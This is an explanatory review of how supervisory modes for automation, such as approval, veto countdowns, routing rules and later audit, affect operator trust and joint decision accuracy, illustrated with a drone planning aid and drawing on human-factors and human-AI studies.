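# Operator Trust and Decision Accuracy under Different Modes of Supervising Automation

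## Supervisory modes, trust and accuracy

*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines supervisory control as starting, monitoring and adjusting a process that otherwise runs automatically. People do this work in power plants, modern aircraft and military command systems, among the examples it gives. By 1984, automation had been creating such jobs for well over a decade, and the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes them as having very high responsibility and very little to do.

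A supervisory mode is the rule that sets what the automation may do alone and when a person can approve, stop or change its actions. Organisations generally choose a mode hoping that the final decisions will be right and that operators will trust the automation about as much as it deserves. These two results can move in opposite directions, so someone who measures only one of them knows little about the other.

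### One planning aid, four modes

An operator at a ground station might have four reconnaissance drones and a list of sites to photograph. A planning aid matches drones to sites and works out the routes from fuel, weather and a map of air defences. It occasionally gets an assignment wrong, for instance because the map is out of date. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues, 2007) describes a similar real system for uncrewed combat aircraft, in which the software drew up a plan of targets and routes, and the operator could accept it, reject it or enter another.

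In approval mode, no drone leaves until the operator approves its assignment. This is often called having the operator "in the loop"; older studies call it management by consent. If the aid routes a drone over a missile battery, the drone stays where it is until the operator responds.

In exception mode, the assignment appears on the screen with a countdown, and the drone leaves when the countdown ends unless the operator stops it. The operator is "on the loop", and an older name for this arrangement is management by exception. A drone with a bad route will still leave if the operator is looking at another screen during the countdown.

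In routing mode, a rule or a second automated check sends some assignments to the operator, such as those that pass close to a known battery, and lets the rest through at once. The operator can catch the bad route only if the rule flags it, and a rule that uses the same outdated map will probably miss it.

Under full automation with later audit, every drone flies, and someone reviews a sample of the flights the next day. The audit comes too late to stop those flights, but it may well reveal the fault in the map and so protect later ones.

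The operator's job differs across the four cases, even though the software is identical. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) starts from the observation that automation changes what people do as well as taking work away from them. Reading proposals, watching a countdown, handling only awkward cases and inspecting old records are different tasks, and a person may be good at one and poor at another.

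### Where the modes come from

These distinctions are usually traced to a ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. The scale runs from manual work to a computer that ignores the person. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) gives a later version in plain wording. The table below condenses that version and adds the nearest supervisory mode in the right-hand column.

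| Level | What the computer does | Nearest mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Manual work |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Advice only |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Advice only |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Advice only |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approval mode |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Exception mode |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person as necessary | Full automation with audit |
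| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Full automation with audit |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it "decides" to | Full automation, audit doubtful |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | Full automation |

Approval is level 5 and veto is level 6. At both levels the computer picks the assignment and carries it out, but the levels differ in what happens if the operator does nothing. If the operator falls asleep, the drones are halted at level 5 but released at level 6. Level 8 is about the last level at which an independent audit makes sense, because an auditor who asks for a record still gets one, whereas at level 9 the software selects what the auditor sees.

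Routing mode has no row of its own because it switches between rows case by case, for example using level 5 for flagged assignments and level 7 for the others.

A single automation level per system is too coarse, since a system does several things before it acts. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore separate four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level, as Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan explain in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*. In the drone example, the four stages are collecting radar and weather data, turning the data into a map of threats, matching drones to sites, and sending a route to a drone.

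Suppose an operator must approve every assignment, but software draws the threat map and nobody checks it. The approval covers the choice and the action but not the analysis, so an operator who checks a bad route against a bad map will find that they agree. At a second station, the operator draws the threat map by hand from the raw reports, then approves assignments in the same way. Both stations run at level 5 for the choice, but the second operator is much more likely to notice that a battery has moved.

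Researchers dispute how well levels and stages of automation can predict an operator's behaviour. Replying to comments by Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning share his concern that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that predictions do not match real-life observations. It is safer to use the levels to describe a design than to predict what people will do with it.

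### What the label leaves open

The phrase "in the loop" is even less precise than a level of automation. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use it for any arrangement in which people take an active part in a system's operation, whether they give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data. They trace it to three traditions. In aviation, the person in the loop is meant to prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning, the person's responses are used for further training. A user of an AI agent (a program that carries out a task in many steps with little direction) may fill all three roles at once by clicking "approve". Mitchell and colleagues add that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable. Two systems with a human in the loop can differ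 in almost all the factors that determine whether that person's involvement is useful.

At least five further settings need fixing before a mode is specific enough to build or to test.

If the operator does not respond, approval mode holds the action and exception mode carries it out. Many approval systems also have a time limit, and a system that carries out the action when the limit expires is in exception mode, even if its manual calls it approval mode. Holding an action can be more dangerous than carrying it out, for example when a nearly critical reactor needs to be shut down and no approval comes. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues give this shutdown as a case where acting unless somebody objects can work well, but they consider the same arrangement risky in military command, where the situation is much more uncertain.

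The Patriot air-defence missile system shows how much the time an operator has to intervene can matter. It has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve a launch, and an automatic mode, in which the operator can veto one. According to Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, crews typically left it in automatic, with about 15 seconds for the veto. Radar interference from neighbouring batteries could also put false targets on the screen, and 15 seconds was too short to identify these or to establish by other means whether an aircraft was friendly. In the Iraq war of 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Confusing displays and poor training also contributed, so the losses do not isolate the effect of the time limit, but they do show that an operator can have the right to intervene and little chance of using it well.

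Operators are likely to check an assignment differently when the display shows a green tick beside it than when it shows fuel figures, the age of the map and the options the software rejected. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan compare two displays for matching missiles to missions. One lists the missiles' capabilities and the missions' requirements in detail, with little filtering. The other summarizes this information in a graphic and uses a search algorithm to narrow the possible solutions. The graphic gives operators less to read, but they cannot question the filtering because they cannot see how it works.

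People are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, which Mitchell and colleagues list as a form of anchoring bias. The operator could instead pick a drone for each site before seeing the aid's pick. Any disagreement would then be informative, because the two judgements would have been made independently. However, the operator would have to duplicate the aid's work for every site, which isn't possible when the veto window is short.

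Cummings, Bruni and colleagues worry that management by consent, or approval mode, puts the operator into every decision, and the number of decisions grows with the number of vehicles. If each drone generates a new assignment every two minutes and a proper check takes 20 seconds, six drones fill all of the operator's time. Eight drones require 160 seconds of checking every 120 seconds. In approval mode, a queue then builds up and drones sit idle unless the operator cuts each check to 15 seconds. In exception mode, an operator who keeps to 20 seconds per check leaves a quarter of the assignments unexamined.

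### Trust, reliance and joint accuracy

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, "will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is therefore relevant only when the operator depends on the planning aid, and she would hardly need to trust the aid if she could verify each route instantly and without effort.

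Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the automation's output or leaving the automation to run. Lee and See connect trust to reliance using a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude, and other factors can affect whether it leads to reliance. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect reliance.

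Some researchers define trust differently. *Trust Us*, a paper on appropriate trust in AI, identifies Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude as one of the two most cited in the field. In the other, from 1995, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which makes it an intention. The paper combines the two in a simple model in which a person weighs trust as an attitude against the perceived risk, and the result is trust as an intention. The drone operator might hold the same opinion of the aid all day but check its routes more closely when they pass over a town. Using "trust" only for the attitude, as Lee and See do, leaves "reliance" for what an observer can record.

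That separation is especially useful when comparing modes, because reliance looks different in each. The operator relies on the aid by pressing a button in approval mode and by doing nothing in exception mode. No one can tell from a log of her inaction whether she trusted the aid, was distracted, or was still reading when the countdown ran out. When a routing rule lets an assignment through, she makes no choice, because the rule's author has already chosen to rely on the aid.

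Accuracy also needs two terms. Reliability is the share of cases in which the automation's own output is correct, and joint accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct after the operator's review. If an aid produces 100 assignments and 90 are correct, its reliability is 90 per cent. In approval mode, the operator might correct seven of the ten errors but also replace nine correct assignments with incorrect ones. The final plan then has 81 + 7 = 88 correct assignments, two fewer than the aid would have produced alone. Supervision improves accuracy only when the operator corrects more errors than she introduces.

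Now put the same aid in routing mode, with a rule that sends 20 assignments to the operator, among them eight of the ten errors. She corrects six of the eight and spoils one of the twelve good ones. Joint accuracy comes to 95 per cent: 78 correct assignments that she never saw, 11 good ones that she left alone and six that she repaired. Her experience of the aid, however, is of software that was right in 12 cases out of 20. If she forms her trust from what passes across her screen, she will rate a 90 per cent aid as a 60 per cent one. The mode has raised accuracy and pushed trust well below what the aid deserves, a failure of calibration, the match between average trust and reliability. (Resolution, the other property of interest, is how well trust separates the aid's right answers from its wrong ones.)

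Exception mode can produce the reverse, with accuracy falling while trust rises. Suppose that with a one-minute veto the operator corrects five of the ten errors and leaves every good assignment alone, for a joint accuracy of 95 per cent. With the veto cut to 15 seconds to keep up with traffic, she corrects only one, and joint accuracy falls to 91 per cent. Unless someone tells her about the failed flights, she has seen four fewer mistakes than before, and she may well report more trust in the aid on a questionnaire at the end of the shift.

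## Measuring the accuracy of operator and automation together

Suppose two drone operators each get 91 of 100 assignments correct, using a planning aid that got 90 right by itself. The first corrected one error and changed nothing else. The second corrected eight errors but made seven correct assignments wrong. Each operator has the same joint accuracy with the aid, but the first needs to find more errors and the second needs to stop overruling correct assignments. Measuring this difference requires scoring the cases the automation got right separately from the cases it got wrong.

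### Four cells and a break-even rule

Each case falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the automation was correct and whether the operator accepted its output. In the table below, r is the automation's reliability, f is the false rejection rate (the share of correct outputs that the operator overrules) and d is the detection rate (the share of wrong outputs that she catches). Each cell shows its share of all cases.

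| | Operator accepts | Operator overrules |
|---|---|---|
| Automation right | Correct decision: r(1 − f) | New error: rf |
| Automation wrong | Missed error: (1 − r)(1 − d) | Corrected error: (1 − r)d |

The arithmetic is simplest when a decision has only two possible answers, such as whether a bag contains a weapon. Overruling a wrong answer then always produces the right one, and overruling a right answer always produces a wrong one. Adding the two cells that end well gives:

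joint accuracy = r(1 − f) + (1 − r)d

Without an operator, accuracy would be r. She adds (1 − r)d by correcting errors and takes away rf by introducing them, so her review raises accuracy only if:

d/f > r/(1 − r)

The right-hand side is the odds that the automation is correct. With a reliability of 0.90, those odds are 9 to 1, so the operator improves accuracy only if she is more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong output as a right one. Suppose she overrules 20 per cent of the wrong outputs and 3 per cent of the right ones. Her ratio is 6.7, and joint accuracy is 0.90 × 0.97 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.893, slightly below the automation's 0.90 alone.

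In 1,000 cases, this operator overrules the automation 47 times, and 27 of those overrulings are mistakes. Under the break-even rule, her review improves accuracy only if more than half of her overrulings are right. An auditor can therefore check whether review helps by sampling the overruled cases, without reopening the much larger number that the operator accepted. That sample will not give the detection rate, because the errors the operator missed are all among the accepted cases.

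The required ratio climbs steeply as the automation improves.

| Reliability | d/f must exceed | Highest f if d = 0.20 | Highest f if d = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 13% | 53% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 5% | 20% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 2.2% | 8.9% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.2% | 0.8% |

When the automation has a reliability of 0.99, an operator who overrules 3 per cent of its correct outputs makes joint accuracy lower than that of the automation alone. Even if she caught every error, joint accuracy would be only 97 per cent.

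When there are more than two possible answers, an operator who catches an error may replace it with another wrong answer. For example, an operator who rejects a route over one missile battery can draw a new route that passes over another. The formula still works if d counts only the errors that end in a correct decision. It also applies to the other supervisory modes. In exception mode, letting the countdown run out counts as acceptance. In routing mode, every case the operator never sees counts as accepted, so an error that the routing rule fails to send her lowers the detection rate just as an error she overlooks would.

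### Errors that differ in cost

Wrong decisions seldom do equal harm, though the analysis so far has counted them equally. Sending a drone over a missile battery may lose the drone, while rejecting a good route may only delay a photograph. If a missed error does k times as much harm as a wrongly overruled output, review reduces the total harm when d/f exceeds r/[k(1 − r)].

With k = 10, the operator who lowered accuracy from 0.90 to 0.893 reduces the total loss. Over 1,000 cases, the automation alone makes 100 errors at 10 units each, a loss of 1,000 units. With her review, 80 of those errors remain and she adds 27 at one unit each, for a loss of 827. When the automation's reliability is 0.99, her review increases the loss from 100 units to about 110.

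These sums leave out her time, which any comparison of modes by cost should include. The value of k should also be set before anyone sees the results, because a large enough k will justify using almost any reviewer who catches something.

### Two baselines

Joint accuracy has to be compared with both the operator's accuracy alone and the automation's accuracy alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call an improvement over the person alone "human augmentation" and an improvement over both the person and the AI "human-AI synergy". In an experiment they use as an example, people alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy, the AI alone with 73 per cent and the two together with 69 per cent. A researcher who compared the joint result only with that of people alone would find a gain of 14 percentage points, but miss that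 using the AI's answers unreviewed would have gained 18.

In classifying images of birds, the AI alone again scored 73 per cent, but people alone scored 81 and the combination scored 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. In terms of the four cells, they would have a higher ratio of d to f, and the odds they had to beat here were less than 3 to 1.

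The accuracy of operators working alone is easy to mismeasure because people improve with practice. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, a study of automated target recognition, participants averaged 70 per cent correct in their first block without the aid and 84 per cent in their second. With the aid they averaged 81 or 82 per cent, depending on its settings. The aid therefore seems to raise accuracy by more than ten points if the first block is the baseline, but to reduce it slightly if the second is. Operators should finish learning the task before anyone records their baseline, or half of them should work unaided first and half aided first.

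The baseline should also be measured with the people who will do the job. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* reports an experiment in which a screening aid improved detection among novices but made no measurable difference to certified screeners. The difference between the two groups' gains fell just short of statistical significance, so the result supports testing the actual workforce more than it supports a general conclusion about experts.

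### How combinations score on average

The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* covers 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, dated January 2020 to June 2023. To be included, an experiment had to report the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers put different tasks on one scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, corrected for small samples.

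Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of the two by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). When people alone were better than the AI, the combination did better than both by 0.46. When the AI alone was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. Combinations lost 0.27 on decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, and gained 0.19 on tasks in which people created something, though that gain could easily have been chance. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

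In more than 95 per cent of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the result applies mostly to advice and approval modes and hardly at all to exception or routing modes. It is also an average of very different results, and sampling error explains almost none of the variation between comparisons. Many of the experiments used a single measure of accuracy, and Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a person may still be worth including if she prevents rare errors with severe consequences. The baseline is also slightly too high, because the higher of two measured scores tends to have benefited more from chance.

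The loss may also depend on when the experiments took place. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the meta-analysis showed no overall gain or loss among the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. A much larger update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), again suggests a loss. It collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. Combinations beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. Excluding the experiments with the most unusual results reduces that loss to 0.20, so its exact size is uncertain.

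AI agents did the searching, reading and extraction for the update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, so the data may contain mistakes. A greater limitation is that only 171 of the comparisons included a figure for the AI alone. For the rest, the published results don't show whether the person and the AI together did better or worse than the AI alone.

### The 70 per cent threshold

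Designers of decision aids often cite a rule from Wickens and Dixon (2007) that an aid less than about 70 per cent reliable is worse than no aid. Wickens and Dixon pooled studies that compared people working unaided with people using an imperfect aid, and looked for the reliability at which aided performance went from worse than unaided to better. In *Separation Management*, a technical note from the US Federal Aviation Administration, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) count 16 studies that met the conditions for inclusion: participants had access to all the raw data and knew that the aid could be wrong, and the study reported enough detail to work out the aid's reliability.

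Rein and colleagues call this an informal meta-analysis and ran a more rigorous one on 12 studies. Their crossover was 65 per cent, close to the original, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 39 to 72 per cent. An aid that is right 60 per cent of the time could therefore be above or below the true crossover.

The figure was meant for judging a conflict probe, which is software that warns air traffic controllers of aircraft likely to come too close together. Whether the probe passed depended on how many harmless aircraft pairs counted as successes because the software had correctly left them alone. Its reliability was above 72 per cent if a large number of them counted and below 39 per cent if none did. Any reliability figure, including the r in the break-even rule, has this weakness and means little unless it comes with a statement of which easy cases it includes.

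Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, put the threshold at 70 to 75 per cent when they describe earlier work. But in their own experiment, which mixed different aids at random, students sorted shapes about as accurately with an aid that was right only half the time as with no aid, though more slowly. People can apparently ignore a useless aid when they can see the evidence for themselves, but doing so takes time.

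The threshold also covers only one of the two comparisons, whether an operator does better with an aid than alone. An aid that is correct 75 per cent of the time could raise an operator's accuracy from 60 to 70 per cent, and a designer who relied on the threshold would not notice that the aid alone was more accurate than the two together.

### Sensitivity and response criterion

Percentage correct is also misleading when one of the two answers is rare. If one bag in 100 contains a weapon, a screener who clears every bag is right 99 per cent of the time. Signal detection theory avoids this problem by separately measuring how well someone distinguishes between two states of the world and how inclined they are to give one answer over the other.

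The theory represents the evidence in each case as a point on a line. The points for bags with weapons and bags without form two overlapping bell curves, with the weapons curve further to the right. The screener sets a cut-off, called the response criterion, and reports a weapon whenever the evidence lies to the right of it. The hit rate is the share of weapons that she reports, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless bags that she reports as weapons. Unlike d and f, which measure her response to the automation, these two rates measure the accuracy of her final answers.

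Sensitivity, written d′ (and unrelated to the detection rate d), is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The position of the criterion is:

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A screener with a negative c is inclined to report weapons, and one with a positive c is reluctant to. A screener with a hit rate of 84 per cent and a false alarm rate of 16 per cent has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. If her supervisor urges her to be more careful, her hit rate may rise to 93 per cent and her false alarm rate to 31 per cent. Her d′ is still 2 but her c is now −0.5, which means she finds more weapons only because she opens more bags.

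### How far operators fall short of the best combination

An operator and an aid would reach their highest joint sensitivity by combining their evidence perfectly. If their errors are independent, this maximum is √(d′operator² + d′aid²). Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, compared real operators with this ideal and with six less efficient ways of combining two judgements.

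Participants looked at images made of blue and orange dots and decided which colour was more common, a difficult task because the split was about 52 to 48. They did 100 trials alone and 100 with an aid that was right 93 per cent of the time. Half started with the aid and half without it. The researchers told them how reliable the aid was and gave them feedback after every trial. In two of the three experiments the aid also showed how strong its evidence was, and one of these two awarded points for correct answers. Each experiment had 36 to 40 participants.

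The aid helped in all three experiments, raising d′ by about half a standard deviation. Assuming the two kinds of image were equally common, accuracy rose from about 84 to 90 per cent. The aid alone scored 93 per cent, and perfectly combining its judgments with the participants' would have reached about 96 per cent. Participants would generally have done better by copying the aid every time, although in the third experiment the difference was just within the range of chance.

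The break-even rule helps explain the shortfall. When both answers are equally common and the aid is 93 per cent accurate, an operator should overrule it only if her own evidence favours the other answer by more than about 13 to 1. Participants leaned towards the aid's answer, but far less than this rule requires. Their sensitivity was closest to that of someone who takes the aid's answer on a random 93 per cent of trials and their own on the rest. However, their pattern of responses did not fit that strategy, so it is unclear how they were deciding.

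Participants gained no measurable benefit from seeing the strength of the aid's evidence, though in theory it should have helped them. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley later presented the aid's output in different formats, but the format did not change how much people depended on the aid. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* repeats the comparison with a task closer to real work and again reports a shortfall.

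The gap between people's actual and best possible performance grows as aids become more reliable. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021), people came near the best possible performance with an aid that was close to guessing and fell well below it with a highly reliable one. A nearly useless aid is easy to use well because the best strategy is to ignore it. In the doctoral thesis *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), people still had better sensitivity with aids that were 85 or 96 per cent reliable than with one that was 60 per cent reliable.

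These results come from short sessions, mostly with people recruited at a university, in which the aid and the operator made independent errors. Operators could do better than these participants if they have information the software lacks, or worse if they depend on the same outdated map as the software.

### Right advice and wrong advice

An overall score can hide large differences in how people perform when the automation fails. In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012) had 100 people perform a simulated military task. Participants had ten seconds to choose the most dangerous enemy unit and a friendly unit to engage it. An aid recommended a pairing, and participants could click to check the distances behind it. In the main part of the experiment, the aid was right on 160 of 200 trials. The researchers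 had selected two groups with different variants of a gene that affects the balance of dopamine and norepinephrine in the brain.

| Percentage of decisions correct | High-enzyme group | Low-enzyme group |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 82.5 | 83.9 |
| Aid right 80% of the time, all trials | 87.6 | 89.9 |
| Trials with right advice | 90.6 | 90.8 |
| Trials with wrong advice | 75.4 | 86.5 |

Across all trials, the groups' accuracy differs by about two points. It is almost identical when the aid's advice is right, but differs by 11 points when the advice is wrong. The low-enzyme group also checked the aid more than twice as often on the trials where it was wrong. Reporting only overall accuracy would hide nearly all of the difference between the groups. That is true even if the genetic explanation is wrong, and the researchers acknowledge that it needs replication.

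Both groups also did better than the 80 per cent aid alone. The high-enzyme group detected 75.4 per cent of the aid's errors and rejected 9.4 per cent of its correct advice. The first rate was about 8 times the second, and it had to be more than 4 times the second for the group to beat the aid. The gain over working unaided is less certain, because everyone did the unaided trials first and may have improved with practice. In a separate block the aid was always right, but participants scored only about 94 per cent because they sometimes changed its advice.

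The gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice varies with the task and the aid. Zhang and colleagues found a gap of about eight points when shapes were difficult to classify and four when they were easy. Wrong advice clearly lowered accuracy when the aid was right 82 per cent of the time, but made no reliable difference when the aid was right half the time. A detection rate measured with one version of an aid may therefore fall when a better version replaces it, while the break-even ratio rises. The researchers excluded four of their 36 participants for scoring below 50 per cent when the better aid gave wrong advice on difficult shapes. This may have removed inattentive people, but it also removed those most likely to follow bad advice, so the true gap could be larger.

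Wrong advice can make people perform worse than no advice. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, sensitivity was highest on trials where the computer was correct, lower where it gave no prompt, and lowest where it was incorrect.

### When there are few errors to count

The better the automation, the less evidence there is about how its operator handles errors. An aid that is right 99 per cent of the time makes about five errors in 500 cases. If the operator catches three, her measured detection rate is 60 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23 to 88 per cent. (This is a 95 per cent confidence interval by Wilson's method, and a more cautious method gives 15 to 95 per cent.)

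Suppose she also overrules two of the 495 right outputs. Her ratio of d to f is then about 150, well above the 99 she needs, and joint accuracy rises from 495 correct decisions to 496. The case for keeping her rests on that one additional correct decision, and there would be no gain if she had missed one more error. Even this may overstate the evidence, because if all five errors came from the same outdated map, they are closer to one test of the operator than to five.

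If she caught 60 of 100 errors, the interval would narrow to between 50 and 69 per cent. Collecting that many errors at this reliability would take about 10,000 ordinary cases, so testers often plant faults.

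## Measuring trust and comparing it with reliance

Researchers can calculate a drone operator's detection rate from the logs and the correct answers. Her trust in the planning aid is an attitude, so they have to infer it from her answers to questions, her actions or her eye movements. These measures often give conflicting results. For example, she may rate the aid poorly on a questionnaire and still approve everything it proposes.

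*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) treats behaviour as a result of trust, so a questionnaire score and a record of behaviour can differ even when both are accurate.

| Measure | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire after a session | Overall attitude to the aid | Changes during the session and differences between cases |
| Single rating, repeated | How trust rises and falls | The beliefs behind it |
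| Estimate of the aid's reliability | Whether the operator expects too much or too little | Whether she will depend on the aid |
| Rating of each case | Whether she doubts the right cases | How she works without interruptions |
| Acceptance, switching or time in use | Reliance | Her reasons |
| Gaze | Which displays she looks at, and how often | What she understood, and why she looked |

### Questionnaires and single ratings

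The questionnaire researchers use most is a checklist that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. It has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 to 7. Seven of the statements are favourable, such as "The system is dependable", and five are unfavourable, such as "I am wary of the system". Researchers often reverse the unfavourable scores and average all 12. One of the favourable statements, "I am familiar with the system", hardly measures trust, since an operator may be familiar with an aid because it keeps failing.

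McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested the checklist on 270 people, who each read a short story about a self-driving car, a phone-plan assistant or a medical diagnosis app. The system had previously performed well in half the stories and badly in the rest. Trust in the medical app averaged 4.66 after good performance and 2.66 after bad, so checklist scores do change with what people know about a system. The answers also fell into two groups, trust and distrust, which a single average can hide. An operator who finds an aid dependable but is wary of it may get the same score as one with no strong opinion.

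Trust scores also predicted whether people said they would follow the system. The system's past performance and people's general attitudes explained 35 to 64 per cent of the variation in these intentions, depending on the system. Adding trust scores to the statistical model raised that to between 73 and 88 per cent. But people rated their trust and their intentions in one sitting, on similar scales, for a system they had only read about, so the result is weak evidence of what they would do with a real one.

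The checklist's twelve questions are too many to ask in the middle of a task, but a single question can be asked repeatedly to track changes in trust that a questionnaire at the end would miss. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025, *How Can I Trust You?*) asked drivers in a simulator over an intercom how much they trusted the system at that moment, eight times in each drive of about 15 minutes. However, many researchers write their own question, so their results are hard to compare. McGrath and colleagues developed a three-item version of the checklist as a compromise. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* points out that even a short questionnaire may be too intrusive for real work. Being asked about trust may also prompt an operator to look at the aid more critically.

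### Disposition, situation and experience

Two operators can give the same trust score for different reasons. Patton's doctoral thesis, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023), describes three kinds of trust that Hoff and Bashir distinguished in 2015. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation of any kind. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, including the risks of the task and the person's mood. Learned trust comes from experience with a particular system.

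An operator might generally like new software, feel cautious this morning because the drones are flying over a town, and remember that the aid sent a drone past a missile battery last week. All three can affect her trust in the aid, but only the memory is evidence about the aid itself. A trust score from her first day at the station mainly reflects her disposition and what people have told her, so a low score doesn't show that the aid has performed badly.

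People's general tendency to trust machines may matter most when a system has performed well. In the experiment by McGrath and colleagues, the correlations between this tendency and trust in the systems were between .41 and .67 for those that had performed well, and between −.09 and .15 for those that had performed badly. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.) People's tendency to trust other people did not correlate significantly with their trust in any of the systems.

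### Calibration and resolution

A trust score of 6 out of 7 cannot be compared directly with a reliability of 90 per cent, because it does not mean that the operator expects the aid to be right six times in seven. Asking the operator how many of the next 100 assignments the aid will get right gives an estimate that can be compared with the aid's record. According to Patton, people generally notice that one aid is more reliable than another but underestimate how reliable each one is.

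Calibration depends only on average trust, while resolution depends on how trust differs between cases where the aid is right and cases where it is wrong. Suppose three operators use an aid that is right in 90 of 100 cases, and each rates her trust in every assignment from 0 to 100.

| Operator | Rating when the aid is right | Rating when the aid is wrong | Average rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
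| A | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| B | 95 | 45 | 90 | 50 |
| C | 75 | 25 | 70 | 50 |

A and B are perfectly calibrated, but only B's trust can help find errors. If each operator has time to check ten assignments, B can check the ten she trusts least and find all ten errors. A has no reason to choose one assignment over another, and ten chosen at random will contain one error on average.

C trusts the aid too little, but she can also find every error by checking the ten assignments she trusts least. Her poor calibration is a problem if the station has a fixed rule, such as checking every assignment rated below 80. Under that rule, B checks ten assignments and C checks all 100.

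Real ratings overlap more than this. A fourth operator might give low ratings to eight of the ten errors and to 12 good assignments, so she would have to check 20 assignments to find eight errors. A common measure of resolution is the chance that a randomly chosen good assignment has a higher rating than a randomly chosen error, with ties counting as half. It is 50 per cent for A, 100 per cent for B and C, and 83 per cent for the fourth operator.

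A questionnaire at the end of a shift cannot measure resolution because it produces one score for all the cases. Measuring it requires a rating for each case, or a record of which cases the operator accepted. Good resolution improves decisions only if she acts on her doubts. She may rightly distrust an assignment and still let the countdown run out. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, discuss a definition of appropriate reliance that requires both telling right advice from wrong and acting on the difference. In practice that means a high detection rate and a low false rejection rate. They found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance from people's actual decisions. Twenty of these studies used novices, and their researchers had not settled on a common formula.

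### Agreement, switching and alarms

The rate at which an operator agrees with the aid is easy to count but overstates her reliance on it. Suppose each decision has two possible answers, she is right 80 per cent of the time by herself, the aid is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. They will both be right in 72 per cent of cases and both wrong in 2 per cent, so she will agree with the aid in 74 per cent of cases even if she never looks at it.

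Researchers can avoid this problem by asking for the operator's answer before showing her the aid's, then counting how often she switches when the two differ. Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a multi-step procedure of this kind. The procedure changes the operator's task, because she may judge the aid's advice differently once she has committed to an answer.

Meyer (2004) distinguished compliance, which is acting on an alarm, from reliance, which is carrying on because there is no alarm. The usual meaning of "reliance" covers both. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* calculates compliance as the share of the aid's alarms that the screener confirms, and reliance as the share of its all-clears that she accepts.

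Combining agreement with alarms and agreement with all-clears into a single rate can hide a serious problem. Suppose an aid raises an alarm on 50 of 1,000 bags. If the screener accepts 931 of the 950 all-clears but confirms only 30 of the 50 alarms, she agrees with the aid on 96 per cent of bags while dismissing two in five alarms.

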